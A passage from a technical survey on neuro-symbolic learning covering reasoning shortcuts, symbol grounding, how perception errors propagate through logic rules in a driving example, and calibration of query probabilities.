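Wang and colleagues also bound the error on each symbol separately, without requiring M-unambiguity. Each bound is the symbol's highest error rate under any pattern of misreading consistent with the observed error on answers. When the answer is the larger of two digits and all digits are equally common, 0 is the hardest digit to learn. A 0 determines the answer only when the other digit is also 0, so most misreadings of it don't change the answer. If all answers are equally common instead, 0 becomes the easiest. An average error rate would hide these differences between symbols, which matters if the hardest symbol to learn stands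 for a pedestrian.

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, object that M-unambiguity assumes $M$ copies of a symbol are a valid input, which is often false. A Sudoku row, for example, cannot repeat a digit. They instead assume that the network already groups its inputs correctly, giving all images of one digit the same symbol and images of different digits different symbols. The only unknown is then which digit each group represents.

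Each training example restricts the possible names, so finding the names is a constraint satisfaction problem, a search for values that meet a set of conditions. He and Li prove that the task is learnable exactly when this problem has only one solution. In that case, the number of examples needed for a concept error of $\epsilon$ grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Whether or not the task is learnable, the expected error with unlimited data is at most $d/L$, where $L$ is the number of symbols and $d$ is the number on which the solutions disagree. If all solutions agree on six of the ten digits, the error is at most 40%. The two solutions for XOR disagree on both symbols, so the bound is 100%.

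All of this depends on the grouping. He and Li prove that without some such restriction, a sufficiently flexible network can fit an ambiguous task perfectly and still get the facts wrong. They suggest pre-training, which tends to make networks group similar images together, but checking whether it has done so for pedestrians at night again requires labels.

### Searching for alternative meanings

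The constraint view also lets us test a task before training a network. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) write the rules and answers as an answer set program and use a solver to find every assignment of meanings, other than the intended one, that satisfies them. If the solver finds none, only the intended meanings fit the rules and answers.

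In one example, four symbols should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the data show only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Even if each symbol must have a different meaning, eight assignments fit. A person can resolve the ambiguity by stating the meanings of the first two symbols. If the first is 0, the last must be 3, and the second determines the third in the same way. In general, if $k$ assignments besides the correct one fit the data and each symbol has $r$ possible meanings, a person must be asked about at least $\log_r(k+1)$ symbols. Asking about every symbol whose meaning differs among the fitting assignments is always enough.

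Takemura and colleagues show that a quicker test, swapping each pair of meanings to see whether the answers change, can miss shortcuts. For example, if the data specify only that each of three symbols is one more than the last, counting in a circle from 0 to 2, then no swap of two meanings fits the data, but changing 0, 1, 2 to 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1 does.

The full test, deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts, is coNP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as the counting needed to compute query probabilities. The solver took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks, though it stopped after 10,000 solutions. The last column below gives the number of meanings that had to be set by hand, under a simple repair procedure, before no alternatives were left.

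| Task | Network outputs | Alternatives | Alternatives if no two outputs share a meaning | Meanings fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (sums of digits 0 to 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (sums of digits of equal parity) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math (arithmetic) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (rendered objects) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | failed |
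| BDD-OIA (dashcam images) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (synthetic driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |

For the last four tasks, Takemura and colleagues used two to eight artificial examples, so a full training set may exclude many of the alternatives. The successful repairs on Kandinsky and BDD-OIA amount to specifying every meaning by hand. The two failures are hard to reconcile with the procedure as described, because each step fixes a new output and 21 steps would fix them all.

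The paper also analyses symmetries, which are relabellings that turn every solution into another solution. Shortcuts related by a symmetry are in effect the same failure with the labels changed, and may be easy to repair together. In the circular example, stating one meaning is enough to determine all three.

In August, Xu (2026) corrected this part in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, which notes that the definition applies one relabelling of one shared set of values everywhere. This does not fit benchmarks such as CLE4EVR, which has two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes. One workaround is to pad these sets to the same length and number their values. For a rule that two objects must match in colour, shape and material, 12 combinations are valid, and the padded definition leaves 90.91% of the pairs among them unexplained by any symmetry. When Xu let each attribute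 have its own relabelling, the figure fell to 0%. Listing the shapes in a different order also changed which of them the padded version treated as interchangeable.

Xu does not dispute the earlier counts of shortcuts, and the search for alternative meanings does not use the symmetry definition. The corrected analysis checks whether symmetries relate all the solutions to one another. A result of 0% means that they do, but there may still be several solutions, which the search would look for. For yes-or-no facts, symmetries relate all the solutions exactly when the solutions are those of a system of XOR equations. The number of solutions to such a system is a power of two, so symmetries cannot relate all three lists that lead to `must_stop`. Deciding whether a rule has any symmetry is hard in the worst case.

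In the same paper, all 94 shortcuts that Xu observed in networks trained on digit arithmetic occurred where the answer was a product of 0. If one digit is 0, the other cannot affect the product, so misreading it doesn't change the answer. When he changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, the shortcuts occurred with 7 instead. A red light plays this role in the driving program, because once the network classifies the light as red, the answer is `must_stop` whether or not there is a pedestrian. Frames with red lights are therefore a good place to look for missed pedestrians.

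### Checks and remedies in order of cost

The first check is to enumerate alternative meanings for the symbols, because this needs no labels and no trained network. For tasks too large to enumerate, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes countrss, a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts with a stated accuracy and confidence. It assumes that the network processes each object separately. Finding no alternatives is evidence about the task under the assumptions of the encoding. Even if the search finds some, the trained network may have learned the right meanings, and the only way to tell is to examine its outputs.

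The next step is to label the facts in a sample of inputs and tabulate what the network reported for each true fact. Systematic shortcuts are easy to catch this way. If the network misreads at least half of the frames that contain a lone pedestrian, the chance that it reads ten such frames correctly is below 0.1%. Rare errors take much larger samples to detect. The table also shows whether a repair is simple. If the network has only exchanged two symbols, an engineer can rename them, but if it has merged two kinds of object into one symbol, no renaming can separate them.

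Training can also use labels for the facts, with a penalty for each fact the network misreads. A few labels can be enough when the rules determine the remaining meanings. The table above suggests that one or two known meanings are enough for the digit tasks. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* compiles a comparison in which this supervision removed all shortcuts on variants of digit addition and on two tasks with geometric objects, but not on BDD-OIA. In the worst case, a flexible network needs labels for every combination of facts, because it can fit the labelled combinations and misread the others. A large pre-trained model could supply the labels more cheaply, but it would make some mistakes.

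Methods that don't use labels for the facts are less reliable. For example, one can require the network to reconstruct each image from its symbols. This penalises a network that maps 2s and 5s to the same symbol, because that symbol doesn't determine which digit was in the image. It doesn't penalise a network that consistently classifies 2s as 5s and 5s as 2s.

Training on several tasks uses additional answers in place of labels for the facts. Suppose the only training pairs for addition are "4, 5" with the sum 9 and "3, 2" with the sum 5. Sixty ways of reading the four digits fit. Adding the answer to "is the first digit larger?" reduces them to 15. Adding the product instead reduces them to four, because exchanging 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* states that the sum and product together leave only the intended reading,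 but that takes all three answers.

The ambulance rules can serve as a second task for the driving program. If the training data record what both an ordinary car and an ambulance on an emergency call should do in each scene, only three of the 26 shortcuts remain. All three concern whether a red light accompanies a pedestrian, and `pedestrian` itself is correct in each. This approach requires a second set of answers, and someone has to find a task that separates the facts that matter.

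Prototypes need very few labels but a different kind of network. The network maps each image to a point in a high-dimensional space, and a concept's prototype is the average of the points for its labelled examples. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the higher the probability of that concept. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested this with one labelled example per concept. DeepProbLog's average F1 score for the facts, which accounts for both missed and false detections, rose from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes.

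*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) also used one labelled example per concept, but trained the network on a stored set of valid solutions, weighting each solution by how well it matches the prototypes. Digit accuracy was 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and 99% on small Sudoku boards, compared with 27% and 32% for a similar method without prototypes. Each pass through the training data took up to 50% less time than with the earlier prototype method.

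These results come from digits and simple shapes, which form clear groups. The proof that prototypes reduce the number of shortcuts assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype, but pedestrians vary far more in appearance than handwritten 3s. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant improvements on BDD-OIA's dashcam images, though the method does not remove every shortcut there.

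When shortcuts remain, a system can at least signal which facts they affect. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes BEARS, a method that trains several networks on the same answers, with an extra loss term that pushes them towards different readings of the facts, and then averages their outputs. In a frame with a lone pedestrian, one network may report only `pedestrian` and another only `red_light`. Both lead to `must_stop`, but the average probability of each fact is 0.5, which shows that the answers do not determine what that fact means. (Treating these averages as independent would wrongly give `may_go` a probability of 0.25.) If the answers determine a fact's meaning, every network gives it nearly the same probability.

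Ensembles of 5 to 10 networks were enough in the experiments, so training takes several times as much computation as usual. BEARS identified the affected facts better than other ways of estimating a network's uncertainty. A later method, NeSyDM, needs only one network, which can represent dependence between facts, and its fact probabilities are at least as reliable as those from BEARS.

The uncertainty from BEARS can guide labelling, though BEARS does not correct any facts itself. Having people label the facts on which the networks disagree most reduced shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing facts by a single network's uncertainty. A single network is often confident about facts it gets wrong. Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

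## How a wrong or missing fact changes the conclusion

A network that has learned the right meanings still misreads some inputs. With a hard handoff, each misreading enters the program as a plain fact, and its effect depends on the rules. A single wrong digit always makes a sum wrong, whereas a car that misses a pedestrian at a red light still stops because of the light. To work out a conclusion's error rate from those of the facts, an engineer has to look at how the rules use each fact.

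### When every fact matters

Suppose a network reads each digit correctly with probability 0.98 and its errors are independent. It then reads two digits correctly with probability $0.98^2$, or 96.0%, and five digits with probability $0.98^5$, or 90.4%. In general, $n$ facts with accuracy $a$ are all correct with probability $a^n$. At 98% accuracy, this probability falls below one half at 35 facts. For five facts to all be correct 99% of the time, each needs an accuracy of 99.8%.

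Manhaeve and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy from 97.20% on one-digit sums to 93.36% on two-digit sums to compounding errors on the individual digits. A one-digit sum uses two images and a two-digit sum uses four, so if the errors were independent, accuracy on two-digit sums would be about $0.972^2$, or 94.5%, which is close to the measured figure.

Realistic scenes involve more facts. Chen and colleagues tested a vision-language model on synthetic driving images, each with 21 yes-or-no facts. Before training on these facts, the model never got all 21 right. After training on labelled facts, it got all 21 right in 37.33% of the test images, which corresponds to about 95% accuracy per fact if the errors are independent.

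Errors may not be independent. In the addition task from the same paper, the untrained model read both numbers correctly in 54.49% of images with six digits and 52.06% of images with fourteen. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate per digit, the second figure would be about 24%. Either the errors cluster in certain images or the model makes fewer of them per digit in longer numbers. However the errors are related, five facts that are each wrong 2% of the time are all correct in 90% to 98% of cases. The figure is 90% if no two errors ever occur together and 98% if all five always do.

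### When an error makes no difference

The car at the red light still stops because the correct `red_light` fact masks the missed pedestrian.

The amount of masking depends on the rules, as Chen and colleagues' results on three tasks show. Their circuit always gives the right answer when all the facts are right, so any right answers beyond those must come from images that the model misread. The last column shows how often this happens.

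| Task | All facts right | Answer right | Share of misread images with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two seven-digit numbers | 52.06% | 52.06% | 0% |
| XOR of seven bits | 48.76% | 60.31% | 23% |
| Do all objects of the same shape share a colour? (seven objects) | 62.43% | 92.21% | 79% |

A wrong digit changes the sum unless another error happens to offset it exactly, which is rare. With XOR, any even number of misread bits cancels out. If each of $n$ bits is wrong independently with probability $q$, the answer is right with probability

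$$\frac{1 + (1-2q)^n}{2}$$

If all seven bits are right 48.76% of the time, the per-bit error rate is $q \approx 0.098$, and the formula gives 61%, close to the observed 60.31%. The colour question has the most masking because a single clashing pair makes the answer "no", regardless of what the model predicted for the other objects.

Masking makes the conclusion more reliable than the facts, but only while the masking fact is present. If the network still misses a pedestrian when the light turns green, the red light no longer masks the error, and the program derives `may_go`. A test that checks only whether the car stops at red lights would never reveal this error.

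### Injecting errors into correct facts

To measure how errors spread without relying on a particular network, Chen and colleagues replaced the network's outputs with the true facts of each test image, flipped each fact independently with probability $p$, and ran the result through the same compiled circuit. They raised $p$ in steps from zero and ran five trials at each level. The four datasets were sums of three-digit numbers, XOR of three bits, the colour question with three objects, and the synthetic driving images.

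With $p = 0$, all facts and answers were correct. As $p$ rose, the accuracy of both fell, but the share of correct answers never dropped below the share of images whose facts were all correct. Sound rules and exact inference already guarantee this lower bound, so the experiment mainly confirms that the compiled circuits compute the intended rules.

The size of the gap above the floor depends on the scene as well as the rules. For the driving program with $p = 0.1$, both facts survive unflipped in 81% of cases, but the conclusion is right more often when there is a reason to stop:

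| True scene | Both facts right | Conclusion right |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 81% | 81% |
| One hazard | 81% | 91% |
| Red light and pedestrian | 81% | 99% |

With one hazard present, the program is wrong only if a flip removes that hazard (probability 0.1) and the other fact stays false (probability 0.9), so the chance of error is 9%. With both present, flips must remove both, so the chance is 1%.

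Unlike these coin flips, real detectors make errors that cluster, and they may miss objects far more often than they report objects that aren't there, or the reverse. A single error rate $p$ doesn't distinguish these two kinds of error, even though they have opposite effects on the program's conclusions.

### Missing facts, false facts and negation

The two rules for `must_stop` contain no negation. With such rules, an extra fact can never remove a conclusion, because every derivation that worked without the fact still works with it. This property is monotonicity. If $C(F)$ is the set of conclusions that follow from the facts $F$, then

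$$F \subseteq G \quad\text{implies}\quad C(F) \subseteq C(G)$$

Suppose the rules are sound and contain no negation. If perception only omits facts, everything the program concludes is true, but it may miss some true conclusions. If perception only adds false facts, the program reaches every true conclusion but may also reach false ones. When both happen, each false conclusion depends on at least one false fact, and a true conclusion is lost only if every derivation of it uses a missing fact. For example, the program wrongly derives `must_stop` only if the network reports a hazard that isn't there. It fails to derive `must_stop` when it should only if the network misses every real hazard.

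Negation as failure reverses this for `may_go`. Removing a fact can make `must_stop` underivable, and `may_go` then becomes true.

| Perception error | Possible effect on `must_stop` | Possible effect on `may_go` |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a real hazard | Wrongly absent | Wrongly present |
| Reports a hazard that isn't there | Wrongly present | Wrongly absent |

In longer programs, one can find the dangerous error by counting the negations between a fact and a conclusion. A missing fact can make the program derive the conclusion wrongly if the number is odd, and a false fact can do so if it is even or zero. In the ambulance rules, a red light requires a stop only if there is no `emergency`, and `may_go` requires that there is no `must_stop`. The fact `red_light` reaches `may_go` through one negation, so the dangerous error is to miss a red light. The fact `emergency` passes through two, so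 the dangerous error is to report an emergency when there is none, which lets the ambulance run a red light on an ordinary trip. Some facts reach a conclusion through both odd and even numbers of negations, as each bit does in XOR, and then either error can produce the conclusion wrongly.

### Matching each error rate to the conclusion it endangers

Because the two errors have opposite effects, an engineer needs two error rates for each fact. The miss rate is the share of real objects that the network fails to detect. The false-alarm rate is the share of frames without the object in which the network falsely detects it.

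Suppose pedestrians appear in 5% of frames and the network misses them in 1% of those, while red lights appear in 10% of frames and it misses them in 0.5% of those. If these are the only hazards, the program can wrongly permit driving only in a frame where the network misses one of them, so

$$P(\text{wrong } \texttt{may\_go}) \le 0.05 \times 0.01 + 0.10 \times 0.005 = 0.001$$

or at most 0.1% of frames. This is the basic risk inequality, restricted to the errors that can cause this particular mistake. The true rate is lower if some frames contain both hazards, because a wrong permission there requires missing both.

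Suppose the false-alarm rates are 1% for pedestrians and 0.5% for red lights. False alarms then occur in up to $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.90 \times 0.005$, or 1.4%, of frames. A single figure for all fact errors would put the risk at up to 1.5%, but 1.4 percentage points of that can only cause needless stops. Combining the rates can also hide an increase in danger. If the network became ten times as likely to miss pedestrians and its false alarms fell by a third, the total would stay close to 1.5%, but the bound on wrong permission would rise from 0.1% to 0.55%.

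Measuring a miss rate takes more work than measuring overall accuracy, because only frames that contain the object count. The 299 error-free frames needed to confirm a rate below 1% must all have a pedestrian in view. If pedestrians appear in 5% of frames, a random sample needs about 6,000 frames to include that many. People also have to check the frames in which the network reported no pedestrian, because the misses are among them.

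Object detection researchers usually measure recall, which is one minus the miss rate, and precision, the share of reported objects that are real. Neither measure depends on which objects a detector misses. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) gives the example of a detector that finds two of the four vehicles in a scene. Its recall is 50% whichever two it finds, but missing the nearest ones is the most dangerous. The paper proposes measuring recall separately for each level of collision risk. For the driving program, the 1% miss rate should likewise refer to pedestrians close enough to require a stop.

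A perception network labels a scene many times as a car approaches it, so the error rates for single frames have to be combined over the whole approach. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, do this for a simulated car approaching a sidewalk. The car must stop just before the sidewalk if a pedestrian is on it and must not stop there otherwise. At each step, the network labels the sidewalk "pedestrian", "object" or "empty", and the controller treats the label as true. A confusion matrix gives the probability of each label for each true scene. The method uses this matrix and the controller to calculate the probability of every possible sequence of movements, and software adds up the probabilities of the sequences that meet the requirement.

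In one paper's example, the network labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as an object with probability 2/15 and as an empty sidewalk with probability 3/15. The car slows down when the label is "pedestrian" or "object". If it starts at top speed, it can stop in time only if the first nine labels are each one of these two and the last is "pedestrian". The probability of this is $(12/15)^9 \times 10/15$, or about 0.089. (The paper prints 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) The calculation treats successive labels as independent, although a network that mislabels one frame will often mislabel the next.

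Badithela and colleagues also varied precision and recall. With high recall and low precision, the car was more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop for no reason. With low recall and high precision, it was less likely to do either. They conclude that maximising precision or recall alone cannot satisfy both requirements. The designer has to decide how many needless stops are acceptable for each pedestrian the car would otherwise miss.

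### Objects that never reach the program

In the two-fact driving program, the network always outputs a number for `pedestrian`. Many systems instead use an object detector, which produces a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The program receives facts about each box. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) describes the usual last step, in which only boxes that score above a chosen threshold count as predictions.

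If a pedestrian's box scores 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the hard handoff drops the box and the program permits driving. The score is still in the log, so an engineer can find it and lower the threshold or switch to a soft handoff. With the soft handoff, if the score is a probability and `red_light` has probability 0.02, the program gives `may_go` a probability of 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.784. If the detector never proposed a box for the pedestrian, neither change helps. Even under the soft handoff, the closed-world assumption sets the pedestrian's probability to zero, so `may_go` gets 0.98. Avoiding this requires treating unreported facts differently, for example by giving each one a range of possible probabilities.

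*A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a program can recover when alternative labels are still available. The experiment used an answer set program to answer questions about coloured solids that a detector found in simple rendered scenes. The program first received only the most likely label for each box. With a poorly trained detector, raising the box threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 increased precision from 84% to 97% but cut recall from 71% to 44%, and correct answers fell from 64.39% to 42.33%.

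They then gave the solver several plausible labels for each box and let it choose among them. The share of correct answers rose to 84.09% at the lower threshold and 82.65% at the higher one. The extra labels made almost no difference when the detector was well trained.

The solver could correct labels because the questions carry information about the scene. If someone asks for the shape of the red object, there must be a red object, so the solver can reject a reading in which the only cylinder is blue and nothing is red. But if the question is whether there is a red object, either answer is possible. The program of Eiter and colleagues answers "false" by negation as failure when it finds no such object, just as the driving program derives `may_go`. Nothing in either program indicates that an object is missing.

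*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces where detectors lose objects. A typical detector proposes regions that might contain something, adjusts and classifies each region, and then discards overlapping boxes. An object can be lost at any of these steps. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7% at a score threshold of 0.3. Both designs date from the 2010s, so these rates are no guide to current detectors.

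Faster R-CNN proposed no suitable region for about 20% of the objects it missed, or roughly 6% of all objects. It proposed regions for most of the others but then classified them as background. Miller and colleagues point out that the proposal step worked reliably in those cases. A warning system could therefore look for regions that the detector first marked as likely objects and later dropped. Such a system would not find the objects that had no suitable proposal.

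Rules that check the detector's output can also be satisfied because a detection is missing. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) includes a rule for pedestrians detected with a probability above 0.8. For the next second, the probability must not fall below 0.7, and the pedestrian's box must not overlap another box. One recorded stream contained no pedestrian detected above 0.8, so it satisfied the rule automatically, as would any stream from a detector that never reports pedestrians.

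### Why missing facts cause few contradictions

A system can sometimes detect a wrong fact because it contradicts other facts. For example, if the system reads that a meeting ended before it began, it can infer that something is wrong. A missing fact rarely causes a contradiction, because there is no statement for the other facts to contradict.

The results on text in *Temporal Reasoning Is Not the Bottleneck* (Tran, 2026) fit this difference. A language model extracts events and their order, and a symbolic engine answers questions about time. The system computes an inconsistency signal from contradictions between the extracted time intervals and an estimate of the language model's uncertainty. A high value triggers a repair. The last two columns count the system's errors when it uses this signal.

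| Input | Accuracy without signal | Accuracy with signal | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event structure supplied | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Partly explicit time relations | 68.4% | 75.1% | 276 | 97 |
| Stories with implied events | 50.3% | 50.2% | 0 | 249 |

The signal helped with the partly explicit relations, where the extracted intervals often conflicted. It did not help with the stories, where it stayed low even when the answers were wrong. Tran explains that the model had not extracted the implied events, so there was nothing to conflict.

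The result for stories is weaker evidence than the paper claims. An accuracy of 50.2% with 249 errors implies about 500 questions. If half of the correct answers are "yes", a program that always answers "no" would produce almost the same figures. Missing events would explain this, but so would missing rules, since the engine also answers "no" when it lacks a rule it needs. The perfect scores come from different datasets with simpler questions, so they don't show which explanation is right. A better test would give the engine hand-written event structures for the same stories and see whether the errors disappear.

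If missing facts go unnoticed, the rules can require positive evidence before they permit anything. In the synthetic driving task that Chen and colleagues use, the car may move forward only if perception reports something that allows it, such as a green light or a clear road. The driving program could have a similar condition:

```
may_go if clear_road and not must_stop
```

The program no longer lets the car go when the list of facts is empty, as it would be if the lens were covered. When a pedestrian is in view, the program now wrongly lets the car go only if the network makes two errors, missing the pedestrian and reporting a clear road. If each error had a probability of 1% and the two were independent, the risk in such a frame would fall from 1% to 0.01%. But a network that misses a pedestrian is likely to report a clear road for the same reason, and in the worst case the risk stays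 at 1%.

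## When a conclusion's probability can be read as its risk of error

With a soft handoff, every conclusion comes with a probability. In the example frame, `may_go` gets 0.9506. This can be read as a 4.94% risk that the car ought to stop only if the query probability is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies.

### The best case

Let the query probability $Q$ be the probability that the program gives to `may_go` in a randomly chosen frame. Let $Y$ be 1 if the car may in fact go and 0 if it should stop. $Q$ is calibrated if $P(Y=1 \mid Q=q) = q$ for every value $q$ that occurs.

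Suppose the car goes only when the program puts the chance of error at $\delta$ or less, so that $Q \ge 1-\delta$. Call these the accepted frames. Their error rate is at most $\delta$:

$$P(Y=0 \mid Q \ge 1-\delta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,P(Y=0 \mid Q) \mid Q \ge 1-\delta\,]$$
$$= \mathbb{E}\,[\,1-Q \mid Q \ge 1-\delta\,] \le \delta$$

The first line averages over the values of $Q$, and the second uses calibration. With $\delta = 0.05$, the car accepts the example frame, and at most 5% of all the frames it accepts are ones where it should have stopped.

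The guarantee needs less than full calibration. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls predictions calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. The guarantee holds if the stated error probabilities are calibrated in this sense on the accepted frames. If they then add up to 300 over 10,000 accepted frames, the car wrongly goes in exactly 300 of them.

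The guarantee also holds if the program overstates the risk. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) therefore define a one-sided measure, the conservative calibration error, which is the largest value of $q - P(Y=1 \mid Q=q)$. If this measure is at most $e$, the error rate among accepted frames is at most $\delta + e$.

Most papers instead report the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between $Q$ and $P(Y=1 \mid Q)$ in either direction. This gives a weaker guarantee, because all the miscalibration may lie in the accepted frames. The bound becomes $\delta$ plus the ECE divided by the share of frames accepted. If the ECE is 0.02 and the car accepts one frame in ten, a nominal 5% risk could be as high as 25%.

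A calibrated network can fail completely on a group of frames, as can one with a low overall error rate. If pedestrians appear in 1% of frames, a network that gives a pedestrian probability of 0.01 for every frame is perfectly calibrated, even though it cannot detect them. Höltgen shows that expected utility correctly predicts the total outcome of many decisions if the predictions are calibrated on each set of events with equal stakes. Hitting someone at 50 km/h is worse than at walking pace, so an engineer should check calibration separately for fast and slow driving.

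### What the semantics guarantees

The distribution semantics guarantees that query probabilities are computed correctly from the given fact probabilities. They all come from one distribution over possible worlds, so `may_go` and `must_stop` always add up to 1, and `must_stop` is never less probable than `pedestrian`. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, calls such answers coherent and points out that they can be coherent on every input and still bear no relation to the truth. If the network gave `pedestrian` a probability of 0.03 in every frame with a person on the crossing, the program would still compute the probability of `may_go` as 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506.

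Coherence checks can still reveal faults without labels, provided they use the perception module's raw answers, because the logic program's own conclusions always pass, even when the network is wrong. A vision-language model answers each question separately, so its answers can be inconsistent. If its average answers to "is there a pedestrian?" and "is the road free of pedestrians?" add up to 1.1, at least one of them is miscalibrated, because the true frequencies add up to 1. Kato uses such conflicts to calculate lower bounds on the calibration error. In tests of four predictors on two datasets, all seven pairs that passed a pilot stage showed miscalibration, with lower bounds from 0.029 to 0.194. A lower bound of zero would not have shown that a predictor was well calibrated, only that the check had found no fault.

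### Calibrated facts are not enough

Suppose two facts, `a` and `b`, are both true on half of the inputs and both false on the other half. The network cannot tell these inputs apart and reports 0.5 for each fact every time. Each report is calibrated, because each fact is true half the time. But the program's probabilities for combinations of the facts are wrong:

| Query | Program's probability | Actual frequency |
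|---|---|---|
| `a` | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `b` | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `a` and `b` | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| `a` or `b` | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| exactly one of them | 0.5 | 0 |

The independence assumption, that the facts are independent given the input, holds in this example because the full input determines both facts. Once we know the input, learning one fact tells us nothing more about the other. But the program receives only the reports, and among inputs with the same reports, the two facts always agree.

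If `a` is `red_light` and `b` is `pedestrian`, the program gives `may_go` a probability of 0.25 when the true frequency is 0.5, which is too cautious. It can also be too permissive. If every frame contained exactly one of the two hazards, with a red light in half of the frames, the same reports would still be calibrated and `may_go` would still get 0.25, although the car should never go.

Suppose that, among all inputs with the same complete list of reports, each fact is true as often as its report states and the facts are independent of one another. The program's sum over worlds then equals the true frequency of the query among those inputs. Kato distinguishes marginal calibration, which compares each report with the frequency among inputs that share that report, from joint calibration, which uses inputs that share the whole list. The list never changes for the two facts above, so they are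 calibrated in both senses, and the error comes only from the dependence between them.

In an arithmetic circuit, if the probabilities of two exclusive alternatives are each calibrated over a set of frames, in Höltgen's sense, then so is their sum. Only the multiplications require independence.

Ruchkin and colleagues bound the error of one such multiplication. They consider a vehicle whose safety proof rests on two assumptions, for example about its starting position and its sensor noise. One monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and the system multiplies the estimates. If the estimates are never further than $e_1$ and $e_2$ from the true frequencies, and their standard deviations are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, then

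$$\text{ECE of the product} \le \max\,[\,4e_1e_2,\;\; \sigma_1\sigma_2 + e_1 + e_2 + e_1e_2\,]$$

The theorem requires, among other things, that the two assumptions be independent given the product. The two-fact example shows why this condition is needed. Its reports are constant and calibrated, so every term on the right-hand side is zero, but the product is off by 0.25.

In their case studies, the product had an ECE of 0.087 for a car climbing a hill and 0.109 for an underwater vehicle tracking a pipeline. The conservative calibration error, which determines the guarantee for accepted cases, was about 0.2 in both. A user who accepted a stated risk of 5% could therefore face an actual risk of about 25%.

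### How errors in the facts carry over

For independent facts there is a simple bound on how far a conclusion's probability can be off. Pick one fact $f_i$ with probability $p_i$ and split the worlds by whether it is true:

$$P(q) = p_i\,P(q \mid f_i) + (1-p_i)\,P(q \mid \text{not } f_i)$$

The query probability is therefore linear in $p_i$, with slope $P(q \mid f_i) - P(q \mid \text{not } f_i)$. The slope lies between −1 and 1, so an error in one fact's probability changes the query by at most the same amount. Replacing the reported probabilities $\hat p_i$ with the true ones, one fact at a time, gives

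$$|\hat P(q) - P(q)| \le \sum_i |\hat p_i - p_i|$$

The actual slopes are often much smaller than 1, and DeepProbLog already computes them for training. In the method of Manhaeve and colleagues, each node of the circuit carries a pair of numbers, a probability and its derivative. Adding nodes adds the pairs, and multiplying them follows the product rule, $(u, u') \times (v, v') = (uv,\; u'v + uv')$. For the derivative with respect to `pedestrian`, "not `red_light`" has the pair (0.98, 0) and "not `pedestrian`" has (0.97, −1), so

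$$(0.98,\, 0) \times (0.97,\, -1) = (0.9506,\, -0.98)$$

Raising the probability of `pedestrian` from 0.03 to 0.10 thus lowers that of `may_go` by 0.98 × 0.07, from 0.9506 to 0.882. If `red_light` had a probability of 0.99, the slope would be only −0.01, and the same change would lower `may_go` by 0.0007. A very probable red light masks most of the effect of a missed pedestrian, just as a certain one masks all of it. Each slope gives the exact effect of changing one fact's probability, but it varies with the probabilities of the other facts. A guarantee against several errors at once therefore needs ranges instead of single probabilities.

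The bound does not cover systems that use rules to exclude impossible readings, because these systems divide by the total probability of the remaining readings. Suppose two digits from 1 to 4 must add up to 5, and the network gives both images probabilities of 0.98, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.01 for 1, 2, 3 and 4. After the division, the reading (1, 4) has a probability of about 0.50. Moving 0.01 from "1" to "4" for the second image raises this to 0.67, so the division has multiplied the change by about 17.

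*Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2020) uses the same rule to show how one error can spread. The images show a 1 and a 4, but the second is so unclear that the network gives each digit a probability of about a quarter. If the network gives the correct reading of the first image a probability of 0.9, the rule supplies the second digit and the system returns (1, 4) with a probability of about 0.9. If a small change to the first image makes the network give 2 a probability of 0.9 instead, the system returns (2, 3), again with a probability of about 0.9. Both digits are then wrong, whereas without the rule only the first would have been.

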